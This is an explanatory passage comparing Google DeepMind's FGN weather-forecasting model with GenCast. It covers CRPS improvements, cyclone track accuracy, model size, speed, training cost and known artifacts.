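Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast on the weather of 2023, using 56 sampled forecasts from each model. The table shows FGN's average improvement in CRPS.

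| Quantity | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Single locations and variables | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions | 8.7% |
| Maxima over regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, computed from two wind components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

The results in the last four rows depend on how locations or variables vary together. They also improve with better marginals, and Alet and colleagues did not re-pair the samples as Yao and colleagues did, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dependence. But noise drawn independently at each location would almost vanish in a regional average, so FGN could hardly have beaten GenCast on regional averages without substantial spatial dependence.

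FGN's three-day forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts. Part of this advantage came from FGN's shorter time step, which suits the software that traces the storms. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps still had smaller errors than GenCast beyond two days.

FGN is also larger than GenCast, with four networks of about 180 million parameters each against GenCast's 57 million in total. FGN's training also included sequences of up to eight forecast steps. Alet and colleagues tested a single smaller network trained only on one-step forecasts, and it still beat GenCast on almost everything, so size is unlikely to explain FGN's whole lead.

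FGN takes just under a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's TPU processors. This is eight times as fast as GenCast, even though FGN is larger and produces twice as many time steps. Training each of its four networks takes about 490 processor-days. Some humidity forecasts show faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because the 32 numbers that make up the shared noise constrain the output slightly too much. One of the trained networks produced unstable forecasts, so the team had to replace it.

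FGN beat WeatherNext Gen, a version of GenCast that Google runs and that was fine-tuned on operational data. Alet and colleagues also built an experimental extension of FGN that predicts cyclones directly, and Google DeepMind publishes the extension's forecasts on a website. In the team's internal evaluations, the extension predicted the tracks, intensities and sizes of storms substantially better than the original FGN, which relies on separate software to trace storms.
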